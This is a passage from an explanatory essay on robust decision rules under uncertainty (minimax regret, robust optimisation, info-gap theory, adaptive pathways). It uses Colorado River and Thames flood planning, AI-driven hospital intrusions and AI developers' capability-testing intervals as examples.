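where *t* runs through all the safeguards on offer, and the rule picks the safeguard whose greatest regret is smallest. Against a strong attacker the medium safeguard costs £31 million and the heavy one £23 million, so the medium one has a regret of £8 million. That is its greatest regret. The heavy safeguard's greatest regret is £12 million, which the group would feel if the attacker proved weak, so minimax regret picks the medium one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who offered it as a practical rule of thumb for people who are vague about their probabilities.

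Satisficing, a word that the economist Herbert Simon made popular, means meeting a set standard everywhere. The planner fixes a limit *L* and accepts any safeguard for which

*C(s, a) ≤ L for every a*.

If the group could survive a loss of £35 million, the medium and heavy safeguards both pass, and it can choose between them on other grounds, such as which disrupts the wards less. At a limit of £25 million only the heavy one passes, and at £20 million none does. The rule suits an organisation whose limit comes from a real constraint, such as its cash reserves or a legal duty. Without one, choosing the limit may amount to choosing the safeguard.

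Expected cost, the fourth rule, needs a probability *p(a)* for each attacker. It picks the safeguard with the lowest

*sum over a of p(a) × C(s, a)*.

If the weak, middling and strong attackers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the medium safeguard costs £9.4 million on average, clearly less than either of the others. Some planners apply several decision rules to see where they agree, as Mengesha and colleagues did in their pilot study of AI crises.

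### How the edge of the range can decide the answer

Suppose someone argues that the group has left out an extreme attacker, against whom the light safeguard would cost £152 million, the medium one £106 million and the heavy one £55 million. Adding this attacker to the envelope raises the medium safeguard's greatest regret from £8 million to £51 million. The heavy safeguard's greatest regret stays at £12 million because it is the cheapest of the three against this attacker, so it becomes the minimax regret choice.

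The planner has changed the choice by moving the edge of the envelope, without learning anything about how likely the extreme attacker is. A small move would have been enough. The choice switches to the heavy safeguard as soon as the medium one costs over £12 million more somewhere in the envelope, and against the strong attacker the gap is already £8 million. If costs rise linearly between the strong attacker and the extreme one, the switch comes less than a tenth of the way along.

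The other rules respond differently. Worst-case choice picked the heavy safeguard before and still does. Satisficing with a limit of £35 million now rejects all three, since even the heavy safeguard costs £55 million at the new edge. Expected cost moves gradually. If the planner gives the extreme attacker a probability *p* and scales the other three down to make room, the heavy safeguard becomes cheaper than the medium one when

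*51p > 6.7(1 − p)*,

which happens when *p* passes about 12 per cent. (The 51 is how much the heavy safeguard saves against the extreme attacker, and the 6.7 is how much more it costs on average against the others.)

An engineer who sets the limit of the capability range may be choosing the safeguard without knowing it. The simplest precaution is to apply the decision rule again with a slightly narrower range and a slightly wider one. If the choice of safeguard changes, managers should debate the limit, and the recorded reasons for it matter more than the choice of rule.

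### Robust optimisation and the price of protection

Worst-case choice can sacrifice a lot of performance when a plan depends on many parameters, because the plan has to allow for all of them going wrong together. Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematics that looks for the best plan that meets its requirements for every value in a set. In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim published a version that addresses this problem by letting the planner limit how many parameters go wrong at once. They called this limit the budget of uncertainty and wrote it as *Γ* (gamma).

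Suppose a plan has to satisfy a requirement of the form *a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≤ b*, where the *x*'s are the planner's decisions and the *a*'s are estimates. Each *aᵢ* may be wrong by up to *dᵢ* in either direction. The planner then demands that

*a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + (the Γ largest of the terms dᵢ|xᵢ|) ≤ b*.

When *Γ* is zero, the planner trusts every estimate. When *Γ* equals the number of parameters, the plan has to work even if every estimate is wrong at once. For a whole number in between, the plan works no matter which *Γ* estimates are wrong by the full amount.

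The hospital might need to restore 100 computers after an intrusion and want to reserve enough technicians' time in advance. Each computer should take two hours but could take from one to three. The hospital would reserve 200 hours if it relied on the two-hour estimate, 300 if it prepared for every computer to take three hours, and 230 with *Γ* set at 30. At £100 an hour, the 30 extra hours would cost £3,000, while full protection would cost an extra £10,000.

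Bertsimas and Sim also showed how much safety such a budget buys. If the errors are independent of one another and each is as likely to help as to hurt, the chance that the plan breaks its requirement is at most

*exp(−Γ² / 2n)*,

where *n* is the number of uncertain parameters. For 100 computers and a budget of 30, this comes to about 1.1 per cent. The hospital has bought nearly all the safety of full protection for less than a third of the price, because independent errors tend to cancel out. The bargain gets worse as the number of parameters falls. With 10 computers and a budget of 3, the formula guarantees only that the chance of failure is below 64 per cent.

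A review of the field by Bertsimas (2011) recommends the approach when the uncertainty is not random or nobody has good information about probabilities. It adds that planners who know the probabilities may still prefer the approach, because its calculations stay manageable when other methods become too slow.

It is risky, however, to assume that errors are independent during an attack. If the intruder has corrupted the tool that restores the computers, all 100 will take three hours and the hospital will be 70 hours short. Intruders have good reason to look for shared weaknesses like this. The planner can address those that someone has anticipated, in this case by treating the tool as a separate parameter and requiring the plan to work without it. The budget is then safer to use for the remaining uncertainty, such as differences between individual machines.

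### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Robust optimisation needs a formula that connects the plan to its results. Planners who have only a simulation, or several that disagree, can use Robust Decision Making, a method that researchers at RAND built around repeated trials. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out its principles in their 2003 book.

An analysis begins with four lists. The first covers uncertainties that the planner cannot control, such as the number of agents in an attack. The second covers the available actions. The third covers the measures of success, which may differ between the people affected. A finance director and a ward sister, for example, will judge an outage differently. The fourth describes how the actions and uncertainties might combine to produce results, usually as a computer model. Analysts can vary the model's structure as well as its settings, though Lempert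 and colleagues warn that varying the structure is harder to automate.

The planner then proposes a plan, and the computer runs it in hundreds to millions of simulated futures. Computer models are usually built to predict accurately, but this one is used to stress-test the plan, so its builders want the futures to be as varied as the evidence allows. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it.

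The next step is to find what the failures have in common. Groves and Lempert did this for water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007). They ran simulations and then used statistics to pick out the combinations of conditions that mattered most to the decision, rather than writing a few scenarios in advance.

Suppose the hospital tests its current recovery plan in 10,000 simulated intrusions and the plan fails in 2,000. The analysts notice that 1,800 of the intrusions involved more than 300 agents and locked the files within half an hour, and that the plan failed in 1,500 of those. This description covers 75 per cent of the failures (its coverage), and 83 per cent of the cases that fit it are failures (its density). A narrower description would usually have higher density and lower coverage. The remaining 500 failures may have another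 cause, such as intruders who waited until every backup contained their software.

The planner revises the plan, perhaps by having machines disconnect automatically when many files change at once, then runs it again while the computer searches for new ways to make it fail. In Lempert and colleagues' demonstration on sustainable development, no fixed plan was robust, and they turned to plans that change as evidence arrives. After a few rounds, the planner usually has a short list of plans, each with a known weakness, and must choose which weakness to accept.

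The analysts spread the runs across the range without asking which futures were likely, so failure in 2,000 of 10,000 runs does not mean a plan has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If they raised the upper limit on agents from 1,000 to 2,000 and sampled again, the plan would fail in more runs even though the attackers had not changed.

Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Their idea derives from Savage's minimax regret but is not identical to it. Comparing options with each other can be misleading when all of them are bad. The heavy safeguard has no regret against the extreme attacker, but its £55 million cost would ruin a group that can survive a loss of only £35 million. A planner with a hard limit should check each option against that limit separately.

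### An application to the Colorado River

In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western United States, and the seven states that share the Colorado River began studying whether the river could keep meeting demand. The Colorado supplies nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. Earlier planners had relied mostly on statistics of past flows, but because the climate was warming, future flows might not resemble past ones. The bureau first hired RAND to try Robust Decision Making on the problem, then adopted the method for the study itself.

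The analysts created 23,508 futures by combining records of past flows, reconstructions of older climates and projections from climate models with six scenarios of demand and two scenarios of reservoir operation. For each future, the bureau's model simulated the rivers and 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. The analysts tracked many results, including hydropower and the health of the river's ecosystems, but focused on two tests of water supply. The upper part of the basin had to send at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream, averaged over ten years (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay more than 1,000 feet above sea level.

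Under existing management, the system failed both tests in many futures. The analysts found that the lower basin was in danger when the long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought in which the flow averaged less than 13 million. Some of these flows came from historical periods with less rain and snow than average. Others came from projections at least 2 °F warmer, in which precipitation stayed below 105 per cent of its historical average. In a warmer basin, therefore, even slightly more rain and snow than in the past might not be enough to prevent these conditions.

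The planners assembled packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation in cities and on farms. One package emphasised reliable supply and another the environment. A third combined all the measures from both, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. The model added measures one at a time when reservoir levels or recent flows fell too low, starting with those that yielded the most water for their cost. This let the analysts compare reliability and cost in every future, and identify measures worth starting soon because the planners were unlikely to regret them.

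The finding about drought is persuasive because it does not depend on climate projections. The historical record already contained the conditions that would leave the lower basin short of water. A planner could have found this with fewer simulations, but only by thinking to combine old droughts with new levels of demand. The study does not show that the resulting plans were better than those another method would have produced, because nobody used another method to plan for the Colorado and compared the results.

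Other water managers have adopted the approach. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that the district has used methods of this kind to test its long-term plans since 2010. Wide use is some evidence that planners find the results helpful, although RAND developed the method and the district paid for the study that RAND describes.

Water planners can also base their models on the physics of rivers and decades of operating experience, while a model of AI agents moving through a hospital network would contain many guesses. Lempert and colleagues consider too narrow a set of futures the greatest danger to their method, and advise analysts to include doubtful futures rather than leave out important ones. That advice works well for discovering how a plan might fail, but it is riskier when the planner then applies minimax regret, because a single doubtful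 future, such as the extreme attacker, can determine the choice. Their answer is to examine the pivotal futures and remove any that prove implausible. The hospital would then have to decide whether an attacker whom nobody can rule out is plausible enough to keep.

### Info-gap theory and its robustness function

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap decision theory for planners who cannot say where the range ends. The planner starts from a best estimate, works out how wrong it could be before each plan stops producing an acceptable result, and chooses the plan that tolerates the largest error.

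Let *ũ* be the best estimate of an uncertain quantity, and let *U(α, ũ)* be the set of all values within a distance *α* of it. As *α* grows, the sets grow too, each containing the last. If *R(d, u)* is the reward from decision *d* when the true value is *u*, and *Rc* is the lowest acceptable reward, then the robustness of the decision is

*α̂(d, Rc) = the largest α for which R(d, u) ≥ Rc for every u in U(α, ũ)*.

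For a quantity that the planner wants to keep low, such as delay, the inequality turns round.

A hospital's best estimate might be an attack by 100 agents. A response team could restore the records in 0.5 + 0.01*u* hours, where *u* is the number of agents. Dividing the network into sealed sections would allow the hospital to restore them in 2 + 0.004*u* hours. (Both formulas are invented.) At the estimate, the team takes 1.5 hours and the sections take 2.4, so a planner who trusted the estimate would choose the team. A planner using info-gap theory would instead compare how far the attack could exceed the estimate before recovery took longer than the four hours the wards can manage without the records. The team stays within that limit for up to 350 agents and the sections for up to 500, so their robustness is 250 and 400 agents respectively, and the planner would choose the sections.

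If the wards could manage for only 2.5 hours, the team would become the better choice, because it would cope with 200 agents and the sections with only 125. The choice depends on how much the hospital demands. The planner can plot robustness against that demand to see where the preference changes, which in this case is at three hours.

The theory also has a second function, which finds the smallest error in the estimate that would make an exceptionally good result possible. If the hospital considered recovery within an hour exceptionally good, the team could achieve it against 50 agents or fewer, but the sections never could. Ben-Haim (2010) expects most designers to rely mainly on the robustness function, since they are usually and rightly averse to risk.

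Critics have charged that info-gap theory is merely worst-case choice under a new name. Ben-Haim replies with cases in which the two methods give different answers, and the hospital example is one such case. Suppose the planner is sure that no attacker has more than 1,000 agents, and the wards can manage for 2.5 hours. At 1,000 agents the team would take 10.5 hours and the sections six, so a planner using worst-case choice would pick the sections. Neither plan can guarantee 2.5 hours across the whole range, but the team meets that limit against more of the possible attackers, so a planner using info-gap theory would pick the team.

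Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician who works on decision theory, nevertheless argues that the method is a special case of Wald's, and his *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010) offers theorems to this effect. The two men can both be right, because they apply the worst case to different things. Ben-Haim compares his rule with one that looks for the least bad delay over a fixed range. But a mathematician can also use *α* as the score, count it only if the plan is acceptable throughout *U(α, ũ)*, and then look for the plan and *α* with the best guaranteed score. This is a worst-case problem whose solution is the info-gap choice. Ben-Haim accepts that worst-case theory can always describe what a user of his method does, if the analyst is free to choose the range afterwards.

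### Does info-gap theory search only near the estimate?

Sniedovich's more damaging objection is that the robustness function measures only how far conditions can depart from the starting estimate before a plan becomes unacceptable. Planners turn to info-gap theory when that estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast, but mathematicians use this kind of measure, called a radius of stability, for small disturbances.

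The hospital's planner must also choose between two backup plans without knowing how long an intruder will wait before locking the files. The planner guesses 60 days but cannot rule out any wait up to a year. The first plan relies on a scanner that recognises the intruder's software only after 30 days, and on backups that go back 90 days. It works for waits of between 30 and 90 days and fails otherwise. The second plan keeps offline backups for a year. It works for any wait up to a year except one of between 80 and 85 days, when a fault in the schedule leaves no usable copy.

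If the guess is 60 days, the first plan still works when the guess is off by up to 30 days, and the second only when it is off by up to 20. Info-gap theory therefore ranks the first plan higher, even though it works for only about 60 of the 365 possible waits and the second works for about 360. If the guess had been 200 days, the first plan would have failed even with no error, and the theory would have ranked the second higher.

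Widening the range does not help. The two plans still score 30 and 20 even if the intruder might wait ten years. Sniedovich's *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, a reply to one of the theory's defenders, argues on these grounds that the method does not account for how severe the uncertainty is.

Ben-Haim answers that the analysis is not local, because the sets around the estimate expand, usually without limit. He also denies that the planner has to believe the estimate, since the purpose of the analysis is to find out how wrong the estimate can be. He grants that a different estimate will usually lead to a different decision. Sniedovich was not persuaded, and in 2011 he posted comments on each of Ben-Haim's answers in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*.

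Sniedovich has the stronger argument on the mathematics. The sets can expand without limit, but the calculation stops at the first value for which the plan fails, so values beyond it don't affect the score. How much this matters depends on the safeguard. In the example with agents, more agents always meant a longer delay, so a plan that failed at one number of agents also failed at every higher number, and the plans ranked the same for any estimate below the first failure. The backups can fail for short waits, long waits or a range of waits in between, so their score can be badly misleading. A planner can guard against this by running both plans across the whole range before calculating robustness, which would have shown the first plan's weakness immediately.

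Ben-Haim also defends robustness by arguing that it can stand in for the probability of success. He cites theorems stating that, under particular conditions, any change that makes a plan more robust also raises its chance of success, or at least does not lower it. The planner could then maximise that chance without knowing what it was. But the conditions do not always hold. If every wait up to a year were equally likely, the first backup plan would succeed about 16 per cent of the time and the second about 99 per cent, even though the first is more robust. To know whether the conditions hold, the planner needs some information about the probabilities, which is what was missing in the first place.

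### The Bayesian objection

Bayesian decision theorists hold that a rational planner should assign every possibility a probability, even if it is only a personal degree of belief, and minimise expected cost. They argue that a planner who refuses is still assuming probabilities and hiding them in the choice of range, as the town did when it stopped its wall at 4 metres.

The three safeguards partly support this. If the group leaves out the extreme attacker and chooses the medium safeguard, it acts like someone who accepts the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the other attackers and thinks the extreme one is less than 12 per cent likely. If it includes the extreme attacker and chooses the heavy safeguard, it acts as though the chance were higher than that. The group could make either choice without anyone considering whether 12 per cent was reasonable.

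The group's choice of the medium safeguard shows very little about what its members believe. Among the original three attackers, suppose a weak one remains twice as likely as a middling one. The heavy safeguard is then the cheapest on average only if the chance of a strong attacker exceeds 51 per cent. If instead a middling attacker remains three times as likely as a strong one, the light safeguard is the cheapest on average only if the chance of a weak attacker exceeds 85 per cent. People with very different beliefs could therefore all agree on the medium safeguard without first settling on one set of probabilities, as a Bayesian might insist they do.

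An envelope also assigns no probabilities to the values inside it, not even equal ones. Ben-Haim stresses that a set without probabilities is consistent with infinitely many distributions, and that equal probabilities are a definite claim about the world. In the hospital's range of 1 to 1,000 agents, if every number is equally likely, there is a 90 per cent chance of more than 100 agents. If every tenfold increase is equally likely, so that 1 to 10 has the same chance as 10 to 100, that chance is about 33 per cent. Either assumption could be meant to express ignorance, but a planner who really was ignorant would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

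In robust optimisation, the link between ranges and probabilities can be an advantage. Bertsimas describes how planners can use a set's size and shape to calculate how much protection it gives, which lets them choose the size deliberately. The guarantee for the 100 computers required only that errors be independent and as likely to help as to hurt, without specifying their distribution. This is a weaker assumption than a full set of probabilities, but it is still an assumption about chance that the planner has to defend.

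Minimax regret is harder to defend, because its choices may not reflect any stable beliefs. Suppose a salesman offers the group a fourth safeguard that costs £40 million against a weak or middling attacker and £10 million against a strong one. It would cost £37 million on average on the original weights, and minimax regret does not pick it either. But regret against a strong attacker is now measured from its £10 million cost. The medium safeguard's greatest regret rises from £8 million to £21 million and the heavy one's from £12 million to £13 million, so the group switches from medium to heavy because of a safeguard it does not want. Expected cost, worst-case choice and satisficing would all rank the medium and heavy safeguards as before.

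A Bayesian planner also has difficulty with attackers outside the range. Assigning probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three attackers leaves zero for every other attacker. The planner could reserve some probability for attackers that nobody has described, but could not work out how well the safeguards would perform against them.

Lempert and colleagues propose introducing probabilities only after the analysis has reduced the uncertainties to a few that matter. They also advise planners to ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. For the hospital group, the experts would then only have to say whether the extreme attacker is more or less than 12 per cent likely. If one says 1 per cent and another 5, they disagree by a factor of five but can still recommend the same safeguard. If the second says 20 per cent, their estimates support different safeguards,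 and the group knows that the disagreement is about whether the probability is above 12 per cent.

This approach helps least with catastrophes. The 12 per cent figure is based on a cost of £106 million if the group chooses the medium safeguard and faces an extreme attacker. If that cost were £10 billion, the heavy safeguard would be worth buying whenever the chance of an extreme attacker was above roughly 1 in 1,500, and no expert on AI-run intrusions has the records to tell whether that chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. The group would have to decide whether to pay an average of £6.7 million extra if no extreme attacker comes, to protect against a loss whose probability nobody can estimate.

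## When capabilities grow faster or slower than expected

The hospital's range covered only the attackers of a single year. Buying and installing a safeguard takes time, and attackers will keep improving in the meantime by an amount nobody can predict exactly. The planner has to estimate how quickly the edges of the range are moving and how long the safeguard must hold before a better one can replace it.

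### How the range widens with time

If a capability doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it has grown by a factor of

*2^(t/d)*.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) fitted this curve to its 50 per cent time horizons for software tasks. The best models' horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record since 2019, but every 88.6 days since 2024. Later estimates fall between the two. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 per cent time horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gave roughly four months.

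| Time ahead | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 88.6 days | Fastest divided by slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 8 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 24 months | 13 | 64 | 302 | 23 |

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. After two years of growth from there, the horizon would reach about 70 hours at the slow rate or 1,600 hours at the fast rate, which is roughly two or 40 working weeks.

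The 88.6-day figure is the less reliable of the two. METR's previous set of tasks gave 108.9 days for the same period, and METR published no confidence interval for either number. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on the new tasks, none from before 2023, so the long trend combines new results with old ones. The new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the tasks also made progress look faster without any change in the models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

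The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. Forecasts based on the two growth rates take about eleven months to differ by that much, so over shorter periods more of the planner's range comes from uncertainty about present models than about future ones. A hospital that applies these rates to intrusions also assumes that skill at breaking into networks grows as fast as skill at software tasks.

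Neither doubling time is a firm limit. Growth could speed up further if AI systems take over more of the research, or it could nearly stop. Failing to plan for a near stop is less dangerous than failing to plan for faster growth. Shah and colleagues expect their plans for Google DeepMind to "fail relatively gracefully" if progress becomes very slow, because the dangers would shrink along with the need for defences. But the money spent on unnecessary defences would still be lost, and for something as expensive as a flood barrier, that loss can be enormous.

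### How long a safeguard has to last

Suppose the planner reviews a safeguard today and finds it adequate. Nobody looks at it again until the next review, *V* days later. If the planner then decides to replace it, the replacement takes a further *L* days to arrive, where *L* is the lead time, and the old safeguard has to hold until it does. If attackers have capability *C* today and the safeguard can withstand capability *S*, the requirement is

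*S ≥ C × 2^((V + L)/d)*,

with *d* set at the shortest doubling time in the planner's range. (Cryptographers plan the replacement of old ciphers around a similar sum, called Mosca's inequality.)

If the hospital reviews its defences every six months and needs 18 months to buy and install new ones, the safeguard has to withstand two years of growth, which is a factor of 302 at METR's faster rate. Monthly reviews reduce the factor to about 92, and constant monitoring reduces it only to 72, because new defences still take 18 months to buy and install. Shortening the lead time helps more. If the hospital cuts it to six months by signing contracts and training staff in advance, the factor falls to 17, even with reviews six months apart.

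That change halves the period from two years to one, which also narrows the range of possible growth. Growth could be anywhere from 13-fold to 302-fold over two years, compared with 3.6-fold to 17-fold over one. To get a similar ratio between the high and low estimates over two years, forecasters would have to halve their uncertainty about the growth rate, from the current range of about 1.9 to 4.1 doublings a year to, say, 2.4 to 3.6. Even then, the safeguard would need to withstand about 140-fold growth, because a better forecast doesn't slow the attackers' progress.

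The growth rate appears hard to estimate more precisely, even with better tests. METR doubled its number of long tasks, which made its measurements of recent models more precise. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the confidence interval for growth since 2023 stayed just as wide, moving from between 1.7 and 2.8 doublings a year to between 2.3 and 3.4. It might have narrowed if METR had been able to retest more of the older models.

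If a forecaster could rule out the fast trend, the requirement would fall from 302 to 13, slightly further than it does with the shorter lead time. No forecaster can do this yet. The hospital can shorten its lead time without settling any argument about AI, although it has to pay for standing contracts and for equipment that may sit idle.

### Signposts and pathways

A planner can start with a weaker safeguard and set a signpost that would show when to upgrade it. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which grew out of work with colleagues for the US Army, James Dewar of RAND describes a method for finding signposts. The planner lists the assumptions behind a plan and identifies those that events could plausibly overturn and whose failure would make the plan fail. For each, the planner chooses a signpost that would show the assumption starting to fail. The planner also looks for shaping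 actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The hospital may be assuming that attackers need at least a week to turn a published fix into a working attack. A suitable signpost would be the first confirmed attack within three days of a fix's publication. As a shaping action, the hospital could press its supplier to publish fewer details of the flaw with each fix. As a hedge, it could install switches that disconnect a ward's machines automatically, and keep the switches off until it needs them.

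A signpost is useful only if it comes early enough. Rearranging the requirement above, the planner should start the upgrade when attackers reach

*S / 2^((V + L)/d)*.

Suppose a safeguard can handle 1,000 agents and would take a year to replace. If the number of agents grows at METR's faster rate, the signpost for starting on a replacement needs to be at about 57 agents. Managers will find it hard to spend money on a replacement when the existing safeguard seems to have seventeen times the capacity it needs, which is a good reason to agree on the signpost in advance.

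Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, extended this reasoning to long sequences of decisions. For each available measure, the planner first finds the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objectives, such as a certain water level. The planner then estimates when those conditions might arrive, which may be 2050 in one scenario and 2090 in another. The measures are drawn as lines on a chart like a metro map, with stations where one measure is no longer enough and the city can change to another. Some early choices rule out later measures, for instance when a council allows houses on the only land where a new barrier could go, so a good first step keeps the valuable later measures available.

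### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used a plan of this kind for more than a decade. After the floods of 1953, the country took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and related defences, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*. The barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, which operators raise to keep out storm tides. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that the barrier's engineers wanted it to protect the city until 2030 against a flood with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Because such defences take so long to plan and build, the Environment Agency had to start thinking about the next ones decades ahead, when nobody knew how far the sea would rise.

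Official projections from 2009 put sea-level rise at London by 2100 at 20 to 83 centimetres, with an extreme range of 93 centimetres to 1.9 metres (reproduced in Wade, Gouldby and colleagues, 2014). The plan's working assumption, according to ClimateChangePost, was a rise of 4 millimetres a year until 2025, increasing in steps to 15 millimetres a year after 2085. That adds up to about 90 centimetres between 2011 and 2100. The planners also included alternative pathways that can cope with more than 4 metres of sea-level rise (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021).

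London's flood planners had assumed that, at worst, the highest water levels, which combine sea level rise with storm surge, would increase by 4.2 metres. In September 2008, while they were still drawing up their plan, the Met Office reported that climate change was less likely to worsen North Sea surges than scientists had thought, and cut the worst case for the century to 2.7 metres. This meant London would probably not need a barrage to shut out the tide altogether before 2100, though it might have begun building one if it had committed to the old worst case.

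The planners assembled four packages of measures. Upgrading the existing barrier at Woolwich or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach initially looked best. They also considered storing floodwater and building a barrier at Gravesend Reach. Each measure has a point at which it stops being enough. If the sea rises far enough, a movable barrier will need pumps to drain the water behind it. In *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, Hall, Harvey and Manning identify this as one of two critical thresholds for the city over the next few centuries.

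Several of the plan's triggers are numerical, including an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Others apply when the water level with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year exceeds 6.5 metres above the national height datum at the barrier, or 5.24 metres at Southend, near the river's mouth. The London Climate Change Partnership stresses that builders have to finish the relevant improvements before the water reaches these thresholds, so the Environment Agency works backwards from projections to set its deadlines.

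Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that closures are limited because staff need enough time with the gates open to maintain them. Higher walls upstream let operators leave the gates open on more of the moderately high tides. The number of closures also depends on how accurately forecasters predict the water level, so better forecasts could delay the trigger even if the sea kept rising at the same rate.

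The agency reviews ten indicators every five years, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and updates the plan every ten. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reports that researchers working on the ten-year review found the estuary's water had risen by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018. Brand and Haigh's team also modelled many possible futures for the barrier, including the natural cycles that make tides higher in some years than others. The model projected enough closures for the agency to bring forward its deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050.

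The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the other changes. The agency still expected to need a new or upgraded barrier by 2070, but moved the deadline for choosing one from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. It increased the time for planning higher defences downstream from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so it had misjudged its own lead times as well as the river. It also reopened the choice of barrier because the costs and benefits of the options had turned out to be much closer than it had thought, a finding that would have come too late to help if London had already picked Long Reach in 2012.

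The dates moved again three years later. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Environment Agency officials had told ministers London might need to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060. The project would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years. With that lead time, the plan's 2040 decision date is early enough for a barrier due in 2070, but a barrier due between 2050 and 2060 requires a decision between 2020 and 2030. According to the same report, closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the higher walls that should help to keep them below that number.

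If those figures are right, London's signposts worked, but its lead times were too long. The barrier's builders expected it to close two or three times a year, and by the mid-2000s it was closing six or seven times, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*. The agency measured the trend and twice moved its dates, but it could not build a barrier any faster. The plan has still done better than a single forecast would have, because it kept London from planning around a barrage and left every option for the barrier available when the economics changed. Independent evidence on the method is scarce. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) quote a finding that "very little work" had gone into evaluating how planners use such pathways, and one of them had earlier written about the Thames project for the Environment Agency.

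Sea level is also an unusually slow-moving threat. At its recent rate, the Thames rises about 18 millimetres in the five years between reviews. In that time, even the slower of METR's doubling times would multiply a capability by more than 600.

### Testing intervals at AI companies

In 2023, AI developers adopted signposts in the form of if-then commitments, a term Karnofsky (2024) uses in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. If a model has a certain capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, the developer must delay the model until certain protections are in place. One of his example tripwires is the ability to guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

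Developers mostly watch for tripwires with tests much easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. Failing such a test shows that a model is below the tripwire, but passing doesn't settle whether it is above. Karnofsky therefore proposes limit evals, the hardest relevant tests that anyone could practically run. In one, a model would have to coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers could fall back on limit evals if capabilities advanced too quickly for the easier tests to be informative. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so a developer that waited until its easy tests stopped working to start designing one would have to wait longer for results.

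Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The company would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. As a buffer, it aimed to set its warning level so that a model at that level would need six times as much effective compute to reach the level Anthropic considered dangerous. A model just under the warning level could then gain fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

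How long that buffer lasts depends on the speed of progress. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and that the amount needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, so a sixfold buffer lasts nearly nine months. Testing every three months would have left Anthropic about six months to get stronger safeguards working. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, lengthened the time-based interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. At the same rate of growth, a sixfold buffer would then have left about three months for that work.

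Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development because of inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause lengthens the doubling time, which a developer can still do when it is too late to shorten the lead time. But it slows only that developer's models, which is presumably why Anthropic objected to it.

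### Google DeepMind's bet on continuity

Shah and colleagues deal with short notice mainly by preferring measures that a developer can put in place quickly, which they call an "anytime" approach. They think very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, and some methods that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready by then, so they focus on measures that fit how companies train models now. At METR's faster rate, with reviews every three months, a measure that takes one month to deploy has to withstand about 2.6-fold growth, while one that takes 18 months has to withstand nearly 150-fold growth. The slower measure may still be worth starting, with the quick one covering the gap until it is ready.

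The approach relies on the company's assumption that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, but not perfectly so, with inputs. It can tolerate sudden gains if they do not take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step, are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each affect a narrow skill rather than everything at once. The less predictable the gains, the wider the safety margins have to be, and at the extreme adequate protection becomes impractical. Emergency efforts can deal with some surprises, but Shah and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive to rely on in general.

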